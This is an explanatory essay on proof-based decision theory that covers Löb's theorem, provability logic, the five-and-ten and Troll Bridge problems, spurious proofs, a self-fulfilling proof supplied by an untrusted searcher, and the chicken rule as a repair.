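# Self-reference and consistency counterexamples for proof-based decision theories

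## Agents that act on what they can prove

In a proof-based decision theory, the agent is a computer program that chooses by searching for mathematical proofs. For each available action, it looks for a proof of what it will get if it takes that action, and it takes the action with the best proven result. Members of the forum LessWrong worked out the first versions around 2010, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, developed them further. They wanted a mathematically exact definition of a good decision that would still apply when the world contains copies of the agent or predictions of what it will do. Such an agent can read its own source code and prove theorems about itself, so it runs into the surprising limits that logicians have known since the 1930s for formal systems with this ability.

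Suppose an agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 points if it crosses safely, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, and the agent will lose 10 points, only if the agent crosses and its system of reasoning contains a contradiction. The agent reasons in ordinary arithmetic, which contains no contradiction, so the bridge is safe. The agent takes the stream anyway, because it has found a valid proof that if it crosses, the bridge blows up.

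The proof goes roughly like this. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing turns out well, and therefore that its own reasoning is free of contradiction. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, only a contradictory system can prove that about itself. So if the agent crosses, its reasoning is contradictory and the troll blows up the bridge. This conclusion is true in the logician's sense, because the agent does not cross, and logic counts an "if" statement with a false first half as true. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents this argument and credits the results behind it to Sam Eisenstat. Demski thinks the agent's idea of what would happen if it crossed "looks crazy". A reader who restated the argument in a similar way replied that the idea seemed sane. Deciding which of them is right requires an exact model of the agent and a modest amount of logic.

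### A universe that calls its agent

The standard model has two programs. The universe, U(), returns a number that is the agent's payoff. The agent, A(), returns a number that stands for an action, and U() calls A() as it runs. Neither program takes any input or uses any randomness, and A() has access to the source code of both. Slepnev (2010) posed the problem in this form in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, formalizing ideas by Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) has an agent choose as though it were settling the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. The task is to write one program A() that makes U() return as high a number as possible, for many different U() and without knowing in advance which one it will face.

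Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that philosophers have argued over since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. As a program, with action 1 for taking the one box and action 2 for taking both, the problem looks like this:

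```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    choice = A()
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    return opaque_box if choice == 1 else opaque_box + 1000
```

The predictor here is a call to A(), since the surest way to predict a deterministic program is to run it. Both calls to A() return the same number, so U() can return only 1,000,000 or 1,000, never the $1,001,000 that a person hopes for when taking both boxes.

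A() cannot compute which action gives the highest utility by running U(), because U() calls A(), which would run U() again, and no call would ever finish.

A slightly cleverer agent edits the program first. It replaces every "A()" in the text with the constant 1, runs the result, does the same with 2, and compares. This works for the program above, but Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives a variant where it fails. In the variant, the prediction comes from another program, A2(), which always returns the same number as A() but has quite different code. Replacing only the visible calls to A() changes the agent's choice but not the prediction, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the prediction is. The agent takes both, as A2() predicted, and the payoff is $1,000. Nesov argues that the problem statement should never have included the dependence of the payoff on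 the action. U() is a constant program whose code determines its output, and it does not take the action as an input. The agent has to work out from the two source codes how its own output affects the result.

Proof does this without either failure. An agent can prove things about a program without running it, so the endless loop never starts. And if the agent can prove that A2() = A(), it can also prove "if A()=1, the prediction is 1", without anybody pointing out the predictor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, count this as an added advantage of the approach. Earlier proposals drew a graph of the world with the agent's algorithm as one node, and someone then had to recognise every copy of the algorithm, including copies in another programming language. A general search for proofs can find these copies instead, but it misses a predictor that happens to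 agree with the agent if there is no proof of the agreement.

### Self-reference

All this supposes that A() can contain a complete description of itself. It can do so through a technique called quining, in which a program constructs its full source text instead of storing it, since a program that stored its full text plus anything else would have to be longer than itself. The program stores a template, which is its own source text with one gap in it, and fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. The result is the program's full source text, which the program can then use, for example to search for proofs about it.

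Sentences of arithmetic can do the same. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication and a principle of induction. PA is about numbers, but every formula is a finite string of symbols and so has a code number, its Gödel number, written ⌜φ⌝ for a formula φ. Proofs and runs of programs also have code numbers, so "A()=1" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. If a program halts with a certain output, PA can prove that it does, with a proof that follows the run step by step.

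The counterpart of quining is the diagonal lemma. For any property C(x) that the language of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝). That is, B is provably equivalent to the claim that B's own code number has the property C. Raatikainen (2015) gives the full construction, which is short, in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

1. Let sub(n) be the code number of the sentence that results when one takes the formula with code number n and puts the numeral n in place of its free variable. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so PA can describe it.
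2. Let D(x) be the formula C(sub(x)), and let k be the code number of D(x).
3. Let B be the sentence D(k), which is C(sub(k)).
4. By the definition in step 1, sub(k) is the code number of D(k), and D(k) is B. So PA proves that B holds exactly when C(⌜B⌝) does.

Any sentence that PA proves equivalent to a condition mentioning that same sentence is a fixed point of the condition.

### Provability, consistency and soundness

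Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can also express "the number y codes a PA proof of φ". We write □φ for the sentence that such a y exists, meaning that PA proves φ, and ⊥ for a fixed absurdity such as 0=1. So □⊥ is the sentence that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ is the sentence that PA is consistent.

Consistency is weaker than soundness. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. PA is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules of inference lead from truths only to truths. Since 0=1 is false, PA does not prove it, and so PA is consistent. This is a good argument, and very few mathematicians doubt its conclusion, but it can't be carried out in PA because it uses a general notion of arithmetical truth that the language of PA cannot define. Gödel showed that PA cannot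 prove its own consistency by any other argument either, and the quickest way to see why is to use a later theorem.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability is provable. Gödel had shown that a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is true but unprovable. His reasoning doesn't settle Henkin's question, because Henkin's sentence could seemingly be either true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction. Martin Löb answered the question three years later by proving a more general result.

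**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The hypothesis is stronger than it looks. PA is sound, so □φ → φ is true for every φ, but PA proves hardly any of these truths. According to the Open Logic Project's textbook, a theory of this kind can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can already prove φ.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the Löb conditions:

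- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite object that PA can check. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ with a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA. Now suppose PA proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
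2. PA therefore proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), and by D1 it proves □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
3. By D2, PA proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ).
4. By D2 again, PA proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
5. By D3, PA proves □ψ → □□ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, PA proves □ψ → □φ.
7. With the supposition that PA proves □φ → φ, it follows that PA proves □ψ → φ.
8. By step 1 the sentence □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ.
9. By D1, PA proves □ψ.
10. From steps 7 and 9, PA proves φ.

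Henkin's question now has an answer. If PA proves φ ↔ □φ, then in particular it proves □φ → φ, so it proves φ.

Suppose a program has the instruction "if PA proves that this program returns 1, return 1; otherwise return 2", and an oracle, an idealised device that correctly answers whether a proof exists. The program returns 1, although nothing in the instruction favours 1 over 2. The instruction can be expressed in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that the program returns 1, then the program returns 1". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the program returns 1, the oracle reports the proof, and the program returns 1. In the opening of his introduction to the theorem for MIRI, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that the institute is interested in the theorem because it illustrates what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

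Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case φ = ⊥ of Löb's theorem. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. So if PA proves ¬□⊥, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, ¬□⊥ is true and PA does not prove it.

This also shows that a theory can be consistent without being sound. Adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives a consistent theory that "proves" PA inconsistent. It is consistent because a contradiction from □⊥ would amount to a PA proof of ¬□⊥, and no such proof exists. PA therefore cannot rule out □⊥, and an agent that reasons in PA has to consider that case whenever its payoff depends on it.

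### Provability logic and its fixed points

Decision problems with predictors and self-inspecting agents produce long chains of □, which would be impractical to work through using code numbers. Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), avoids them. Its formulas contain variables such as p and q, the usual connectives, and □. Its axioms are the tautologies, D2, and Löb's theorem in the form □(□A → A) → □A, and its rules are modus ponens and the step from a theorem A to □A. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence that results from substituting sentences for the variables. A computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, even though PA is undecidable.

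GL also has a fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin found independently in 1975. Let A(p) be a formula in which every p stands inside some □. Then there is a formula B, without p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. The condition on p is needed because every sentence satisfies p ↔ p and no sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p. When the condition holds, a self-referential definition has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and there are algorithms for computing it. *A primer on provability logic* explains that the same is true of several definitions that refer to one another. Decision problems take this form, with a sentence for each action of the agent and another for each outcome of the universe.

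We can change the oracle program above to do the opposite of what PA proves: "if PA proves that this program returns 1, return 2; otherwise return 1". If p stands for "the program returns 1", the definition is p ↔ ¬□p. Two short arguments show that the solution is p ↔ ¬□⊥.

- *From p to ¬□⊥.* A contradiction implies everything, so □⊥ → □p. Turned round, this is ¬□p → ¬□⊥. Since p is equivalent to ¬□p, p implies ¬□⊥.
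- *From ¬□⊥ to p.* Suppose □p. By D3, □□p. But PA also proves p → ¬□p, so by D2 □p gives □¬□p. Now both □p and ¬□p are provable, hence □⊥. This shows □p → □⊥, which turned round is ¬□⊥ → ¬□p, and ¬□p is equivalent to p.

So the program returns 1 if and only if PA is consistent. It does return 1, and PA cannot prove that it does.

One can check such answers mechanically using a semantics for GL described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which □A is true at a possible world when A is true at every world accessible from it. For sentences without variables, one can take the worlds to be levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, with □A true at a level when A is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed sentence is true there, even □⊥.

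| Level | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ | □p | p (defined as ¬□p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | true |
| 2 and above | false | true | false | true |

The columns for ¬□⊥ and p agree at every level, as they should. PA proves a sentence of this kind exactly when it is true at every level. The sentence is true as a statement about numbers if it is true at all levels from some point on. Since p is false only at level 0, it is true but PA cannot prove it.

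PA cannot prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥, so adding this sentence as an axiom gives a stronger theory, PA+1. PA+1 is sound, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency either. Adding that as an axiom gives PA+2, and in general PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent. In the picture of levels, PA+n proves exactly the variable-free sentences that are true at level n and every level above it. PA+1 therefore proves that the contrary program returns 1. A predictor that reasons in PA+1 can prove things about an agent reasoning in PA that the agent cannot prove about itself.

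### The simplest proof-based agent

Slepnev's 2010 agent goes through every PA proof up to some fixed length and keeps those whose conclusion has the form "A()=a → U()=u", for any action a and payoff u. It then picks the conclusion with the largest u and returns the corresponding a.

On Newcomb's problem, the search soon finds two theorems. If A()=1, then the prediction and the choice are both 1, so U()=1,000,000. If A()=2, both are 2, so U()=1,000. Each proof uses only the text of U(), not how A() works. The agent returns 1 and receives 1,000,000. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their physical effects, takes both boxes because it holds the prediction fixed while varying the choice. It therefore compares outcomes that U() cannot produce.

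A() is deterministic and returns 1, so "A()=2" is false, and a false premise implies everything. Both "A()=2 → U()=1,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000" are therefore true. Why doesn't the agent prove the second one and take both boxes, expecting a billion?

If the agent found a proof that A()≠2 at least a few lines shorter than the length limit, it would also find a proof that A()=2 implies a payoff of a billion, or of any larger number that fits. It would pick the largest payoff, which belongs to action 2, and return 2. PA would then have proved something false, which is impossible because PA is sound. By the same reasoning, the agent never proves two different payoffs for the action it rejects, if the proofs are again a little shorter than the limit, since together they would refute that action. Each option therefore has a single coherent consequence, even though all but one of the options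 are logically impossible.

One of Slepnev's readers wondered why the agent cannot go through this argument itself, conclude that A()=1, and so refute A()=2. One reason is that the argument assumes PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove. Another is the limit on proof length. Since A() halts, PA can prove A()=1 by tracing the run, but the trace includes the agent's whole search, so it is longer than any proof the search covers.

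"A()=a → U()=u" was appealing as an account of what an action leads to because an agent that acts on a proved implication makes its premise true, and since PA is sound, the agent gets the payoff stated in the conclusion. Predictors and copies need no special treatment. The account also requires no prior theory of counterfactuals, that is, of claims about what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. Such theories were, and still are, hard to find. Slepnev hoped that results of this sort would eventually make a separate theory unnecessary, at least for an agent's reasoning about itself.

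The guarantee covers only the action taken. Another reader of the same post gave the example of a universe that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An adviser tells the agent that taking action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and taking action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, losing 995. Yet both statements were true, the first because the agent did not take action 1. Slepnev replied that true statements differ from provable ones, and that this difference may be central to decision theory. His agent is safe from the bad adviser because it acts on provable implications and completes its search before acting. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a follow-up based on joint work with Nesov, Slepnev (2011) warns that an agent has no such protection if it searches without a length limit and stops at the first proofs it finds acceptable.

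## How a valid proof can make an agent take five dollars instead of ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and all it cares about is how much money it gets. There is no predictor and no second copy of the agent. The universe returns whatever the agent returns:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5: return 5
```

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the problem to show why an agent has trouble reasoning about its own actions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Their agent looks sensible:

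```
def A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y)", with x, y in {0, 5, 10}
    if the search found a proof with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent searches for a proof that taking the five is better, and takes the ten if it doesn't find one. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the five isn't better.

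### The derivation

Let P be the sentence "(A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=0)". This means that if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0. P has the form the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0.

1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent's search then finds a proof with x greater than y, so the agent returns 5. In symbols, □P → A()=5.
2. If the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5. So the first half of P is true.
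3. If the agent returns 5, it does not return 10. So "A()=10" is false, and "A()=10 → U()=0" is true because its antecedent is false. This is the second half of P.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give A()=5 → P. Together with line 1, this gives □P → P.
5. Lines 1 to 4 use nothing except the source code of the two programs, which PA can reason about too. So PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

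The usual form of Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but this agent eventually stops searching. Bounded forms of the theorem cover long but finite searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a bounded form to a program that looks for a proof of a single sentence about its own behaviour.

We can shorten the argument. PA can prove from the code of U() that taking the ten gives 10. Under P, taking the ten gives 0, so P can hold only if the agent does not take the ten, and PA can prove that P is equivalent to A()=5. The agent's rule then amounts to "if PA proves that this program returns 5, return 5; otherwise return 10". This is the oracle program that returned 1 because PA proved that it would, with dollar amounts in place of 1 and 2. The agent would still take the five if the other bill were worth a million dollars. *Thoughts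 on the 5-10 Problem* makes the same simplification and comments that a proof that you will do something is not a good reason to do it.

Several readers of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a shorter version of the same material, asked why the argument doesn't work equally well for R, the statement "taking the ten gives 10 and taking the five gives 0". A proof of R in PA would seem to make the agent take the ten, which would make R true. One of the readers, Eigil Rischel, worked out the answer. The agent takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is better, and otherwise takes the ten. A proof of R therefore guarantees that it takes the ten only if PA is consistent and so has no proof that the five is better. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot derive □R → R in the same way. Demski agreed that the asymmetry comes entirely from the agent's source code. If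 the code looked for a proof that the ten is better and otherwise took the five, the agent would take the ten, by Löb's theorem.

### The proof is valid and its conclusion is true

No step in the proof is false. The agent takes the five and gets 5, which agrees with P. It does not take the ten, so "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" is true as a material conditional, the only kind of "if" in PA. PA also proves "if it takes the ten, it gets 10". Together, the two statements about the ten imply that the agent doesn't take it, which is true.

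Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad result, where the conclusion holds only because the agent will not take that action. Searching longer does not help, because the search will still include the proof of P. The agent may well find the ordinary proof that the five gives 5 and the ten gives 10, perhaps long before the spurious one, but that proof has no effect because the code checks only for proofs with x > y.

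Slepnev's 2010 agent doesn't have this weakness, because it acts on the largest payoff it can prove. If it proved that it won't take the ten, it could prove a payoff of a billion for the ten as easily as a payoff of 0. Demski and Garrabrant's agent responds to a proof of a spuriously low payoff for the ten, but has no way to respond to a proof of a spuriously high one.

The derivation needs PA to prove □P → P only for this particular P, and PA can do so because the agent responds to a proof of P with an action that makes P true. A commenter on *pitfalls with proofs*, an introduction to these problems, objected that any agent of this kind must be inconsistent, because a system that can prove □φ → φ for every φ is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. The derivation doesn't require such a system.

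Another reader, Ian Televan, accepted the derivation but denied that anything had gone wrong. The program is written to return 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, and it finds one. Nobody defined it to compute the action with the highest payoff. Demski answered that a designer wants an agent that does well, and that someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might write this one by accident. He added that people had seriously proposed something like it. The program is also a poor model of human reasoning. A person who knows that they'll take the ten may have an absurd idea of what would happen if they took the five ("I'd have to be blind!"), but this does no harm because they still take the ten. The agent has an equally absurd idea about taking the ten, so it takes the five and never finds out that the idea is wrong.

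### Provable, and found by the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the agent take the ten by default, and the five only if it finds the right sort of proof. They also consider an agent that stops at the first proof it finds about what both actions lead to, and takes the action that proof favours. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the proof that taking the five gives 5 and taking the ten gives 10 is very short.

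*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* uses the difference between the two agents to object to line 1 of the derivation, the step from "PA proves P" to "the agent returns 5". A proof of P may exist among the infinitely many PA proofs, but the agent acts on what its own search finds. If it stops at the first proof that compares the two actions, a proof favouring the ten might come earlier. To rule that out, the agent would have to know that PA doesn't prove conflicting things, which it cannot prove. If the programmer instead told the agent to look only for P, line 1 holds, but the result is uninteresting, because an agent that acts only on a proof that the five is better can only take the five or run forever.

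One person replied that the five-and-ten problem does not depend on any particular algorithm, and that the question is what an agent that takes the ten should think about its own reasoning in the case where it takes the five. The objector reasonably answered that this does not resolve the disputed step.

A better reply is that the dilemma leaves out Demski and Garrabrant's own agent. That agent keeps searching after it finds a proof that favours the ten, so it doesn't matter whether such a proof comes first. P isn't hard-coded into the agent either. It takes the five if it finds any proof that the five is better, whatever the numbers, and takes the ten if its search runs out.

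Such an agent isn't especially contrived either. Benja Fallenstein, whom Slepnev credits with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, worked out which designs are vulnerable. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) begins with an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. This agent is safe because it makes the antecedent of its proof true by acting on it, and it doesn't need to prove anything about the actions it rejects. An agent becomes vulnerable when it compares actions, because it then relies on an implication whose antecedent it is about to make false.

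This problem also affects agents that don't look for the best possible action, which realistic agents can rarely find. Fallenstein's "meliorizer", for example, has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action is better. If the fallback is to take the ten, the meliorizer can prove that the ten gives 1 and take the five, which makes the statement about the ten true. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer.

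The objection is serious for agents without a fallback, and Benson-Tilsen (2014) had already identified the same weak point in *UDT with Known Search Order*. He writes out the Löbian argument for an agent that proves a payoff for each action and picks the highest, and he stars the two lines that go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". Those lines cannot always be valid, because the same argument would then also show that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. They are valid if the agent knows enough about its own search order.

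Benson-Tilsen then builds a model in which it does. The agent has an oracle for what PA can prove and a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes through each list in order, asking the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. After going through all the actions, it takes the one with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose it faces the five-and-ten problem, its list for taking the five begins with 5, and its list for taking the ten begins with 0.

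- PA proves from the code of U() that the five gives 5, so the agent records 5 for the five.
- Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the ten. Then PA proves every claim about what taking the ten leads to, including the claim that it gives 0. The agent asks about 0 first, records 0 for the ten, and takes the five.
- So if PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, the agent does not take it. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take the ten.

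The agent takes the five. If 10 is moved to the top of the list for the ten, the oracle answers yes to the first question, the agent records 10, and it takes the ten. The universe, the axioms and the rule for comparing payoffs are unchanged. Benson-Tilsen proves that in his model the agent's choice depends only on the true payoff of each action and the payoff that comes first on each list. He also shows that the only order safe in every case is one that works like the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take.

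The objection is right that Löb's theorem alone doesn't make every agent that compares actions by proof fail. Whether an agent fails also depends on how it searches and what it can prove about its search. As Demski remarked to one of his readers, the order of the search can affect which theorems are true here, though people who write theorem provers usually think of it as a matter of speed.

### A malicious proof searcher

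So far, the agent has searched for proofs itself. Suppose instead that it receives a finished proof from elsewhere and only checks it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) shows that this is not a safe way to use untrusted help, even though an invalid proof would fail the check.

In his example, action 1 gives 5 and anything else gives 10. A function Q() supplies a proof, and the agent A receives it as its input:

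```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1: return 5
    else: return 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is valid and shows, for some action a and payoff u,
       that A(Q())=a gives u and any other output gives at most u:
        return a
    else:
        decide in some other way
```

The agent accepts a proof recommending an action only if the proof shows that no other action does better. The statement is about A(Q()) because a proof can't contain a complete copy of itself but can mention the program that produces it.

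Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=1 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 implies U()≤5". It recommends action 1, the worse one. Slepnev defines Q() as the program that goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. X and Q refer to each other, which quining allows.

If X is provable, Q() finds a proof and passes it to the agent. The agent checks it, finds it valid and returns 1. U() then returns 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. Q() therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

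This version avoids the objection that a proof may exist without being found, because Q() searches only for a proof of X and will find one if it exists. In the comments, Nesov compared this to motivated skepticism. An ordinary searcher accepts any proof, whereas Q() ignores the natural ones, and this bias is enough to make X true as long as the agent acts on the proof it receives. Slepnev concluded that "valid mathematical arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions". Checking a proof protects the agent from false statements, but not from someone who chooses which true statements to prove when the agent's response helps determine what is true.

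It also matters that Q() is separate from the agent. Another commenter asked whether a universe could be built to trick an agent that does its own search, takes proofs in order of length and acts on the first recommendation. Slepnev said he didn't know. A reader tried several times to build one, and Slepnev objected that "if X is provable, then X" no longer follows from reading the code, because the agent might find another proof first.

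Slepnev did think that a designer could build a bad searcher by accident. Suppose U() runs a long computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that the ten is best has to follow this computation, so it becomes long, while the spurious proof in favour of action 1 can ignore that branch and stays about the same length. If the designer then made the searcher start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs, to save time, it would find the spurious proof. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent could even take the right action because of a spurious proof. Slepnev sketches this case without working it out, and Benson-Tilsen's starred lines apply to it, because the Löbian argument still requires that the searcher provably reach the spurious proof first. Demski and Garrabrant make the same claim about the lengths of the proofs, also informally.

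### A little uncertainty

Many people first object that no real agent could be certain of its own action. Even if it knew its source code perfectly, a stray particle could flip a bit in its hardware. If there is some chance that the agent takes the ten, then "it takes the ten" isn't simply false, and it seems one can no longer prove whatever one likes from it.

Demski and Garrabrant think that making the agent uncertain about its own action often fails to solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual argument within that 95%. Even when the uncertainty gives the agent a well-defined expectation for the action it avoids, that expectation may be silly. They imagine an agent that is confident it will take the path on the left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other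 bad things would follow, so it goes left. If that is its whole reason for always going left, it has made a mistake, even though none of its probabilities is zero.

A reader of *Decision Theory* with the username Gurkenglas proposed a more careful version in which the agent's options are probabilities. "Taking the five" means taking it with probability 1−ε and taking the ten with probability ε, where ε is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If the agent proved that the five gives 5 and the ten gives 0, it would choose the five and expect 5−5ε. But the ten really gives 10, so the agent would get 5+5ε. Acting on the proof would make its conclusion false, so the loop that Löb's theorem needs never starts.

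This does block the original derivation. Garrabrant replied that it's more than uncertainty, since it treats the agent as really taking the ten with some tiny probability, and that it relies on a clean boundary between the agent and everything else. In his example, the agent has a twin that runs the same source code and faces the same choice, and both get 0 if they choose differently. The agent discards any proof about its own action, because there is always a chance it does otherwise, but it accepts proofs about its twin's action. It can prove that the twin does the same as it does, so taking the ten gives 10. It can also prove by Löb's theorem that the twin takes the five, so taking the ten gives 0. Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting answers defaults to the five. The twin does so too, which completes the Löbian argument.

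Gurkenglas answered that the twin has the same tiny chance of deviating, so the agent can't prove what the twin does or that the two match. It can prove only that they almost certainly match, and then taking the ten is the better choice. That seems right as far as it goes, and Garrabrant's example does not refute an agent that allows for chance in its copies as well as in itself.

But such an agent has to know where its copies are, a difficulty Slepnev recognized in 2012, when a reader suggested randomness as a fix for his example. Take Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs a copy of the agent. If one random variable governs both the agent and the copy, whoever wrote the problem has already told the agent where its copy is, which the agent was supposed to find out by proof. If each has its own randomness, the agent's random deviations are unconnected to the prediction, so the agent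 can't learn from them how the prediction depends on its choice and must still work that out by logic.

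## The view that the proof search can be repaired

The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem all depend on one implication: if PA proves that the agent won't take the ten, then the agent doesn't take it. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent won't take the ten. An agent that responded to such a proof by taking the ten would block this argument.

People who favour this repair would keep proof as the basis of choice, because it still lets an agent find its own copies and predictors, and because the failures seem to come from the proof search. Benson-Tilsen's agent, for example, switched from taking the five to taking the ten when only its search order changed.

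### The chicken rule

The repair is to have the agent take any action that PA proves it won't take. Vladimir Nesov worked it out in April 2011, and in a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he gives his original wording as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." The rule is usually named after the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

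*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) compares the rule to the standard proof that no program can predict whether every program halts. If such a predictor existed, another program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. An agent can likewise do the opposite of whatever its theorem prover predicts it will do. Since PA is sound, it never makes a false prediction about the agent, so it makes no prediction at all.

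Slepnev's version of the agent has a halting oracle, which correctly determines whether any given program halts. The agent uses it only to find out whether PA proves a sentence, by checking whether a program that searches for a PA proof of that sentence would halt.

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u such that PA proves "A()=a → U()=u"
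        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule. PA "refutes" an action when it proves that the agent won't take it. In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both. Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.

Both implications follow from the text of U() alone, as they did for Slepnev's 2010 agent.

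**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

1. Suppose PA proves some other payoff for action 1, for example A()=1 → U()=42.
2. By Lemma 1, PA also proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000. Since U() returns only one number, PA proves A()≠1.
3. The first loop therefore returns an action that PA refutes. This is action 1, or action 2 if the loop checks that first and PA refutes it too.
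4. PA has then proved that the agent won't take an action that it does take. This is impossible if PA is sound.

The same argument works for action 2. So the first loop never returns anything, the second loop finds 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, and the agent takes one box.

Slepnev first wrote that a rival payoff would make PA inconsistent, and a reader pointed out that it would only make PA unsound. The difference matters because an agent can choose badly even when its theory is consistent. Suppose an agent with two actions reasons in PA plus the false axiom □⊥, which is a consistent theory. This theory proves that it proves everything, including that the agent won't take the action it checks first. By the chicken rule, the theory then proves that the agent takes that action, and so doesn't take the other one. The same rule makes the agent take the other one, whatever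 the payoffs are.

PA can't prove Lemma 2. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so any claim that PA fails to prove something implies that PA is consistent. The agent therefore can't verify that its own method works, though someone reasoning in a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, can.

### The five-and-ten problem again

The same agent takes the ten. PA proves from the text of U() that taking the five gives 5 and taking the ten gives 10. If PA also proved a different payoff for either bill, it would refute that action, meaning it would prove that the agent does not take it. The agent would then take an action that PA had refuted.

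With the chicken rule, the Löbian argument fails at its first line because PA cannot prove □P → P, where P is again the sentence "the five gives 5 and the ten gives 0". If PA proved P, it would also prove that the agent does not take the ten. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the ten, which would make P false, unless PA also proved that the agent does not take the five, in which case PA would be inconsistent. So a proof of P no longer leads the agent to make P true.

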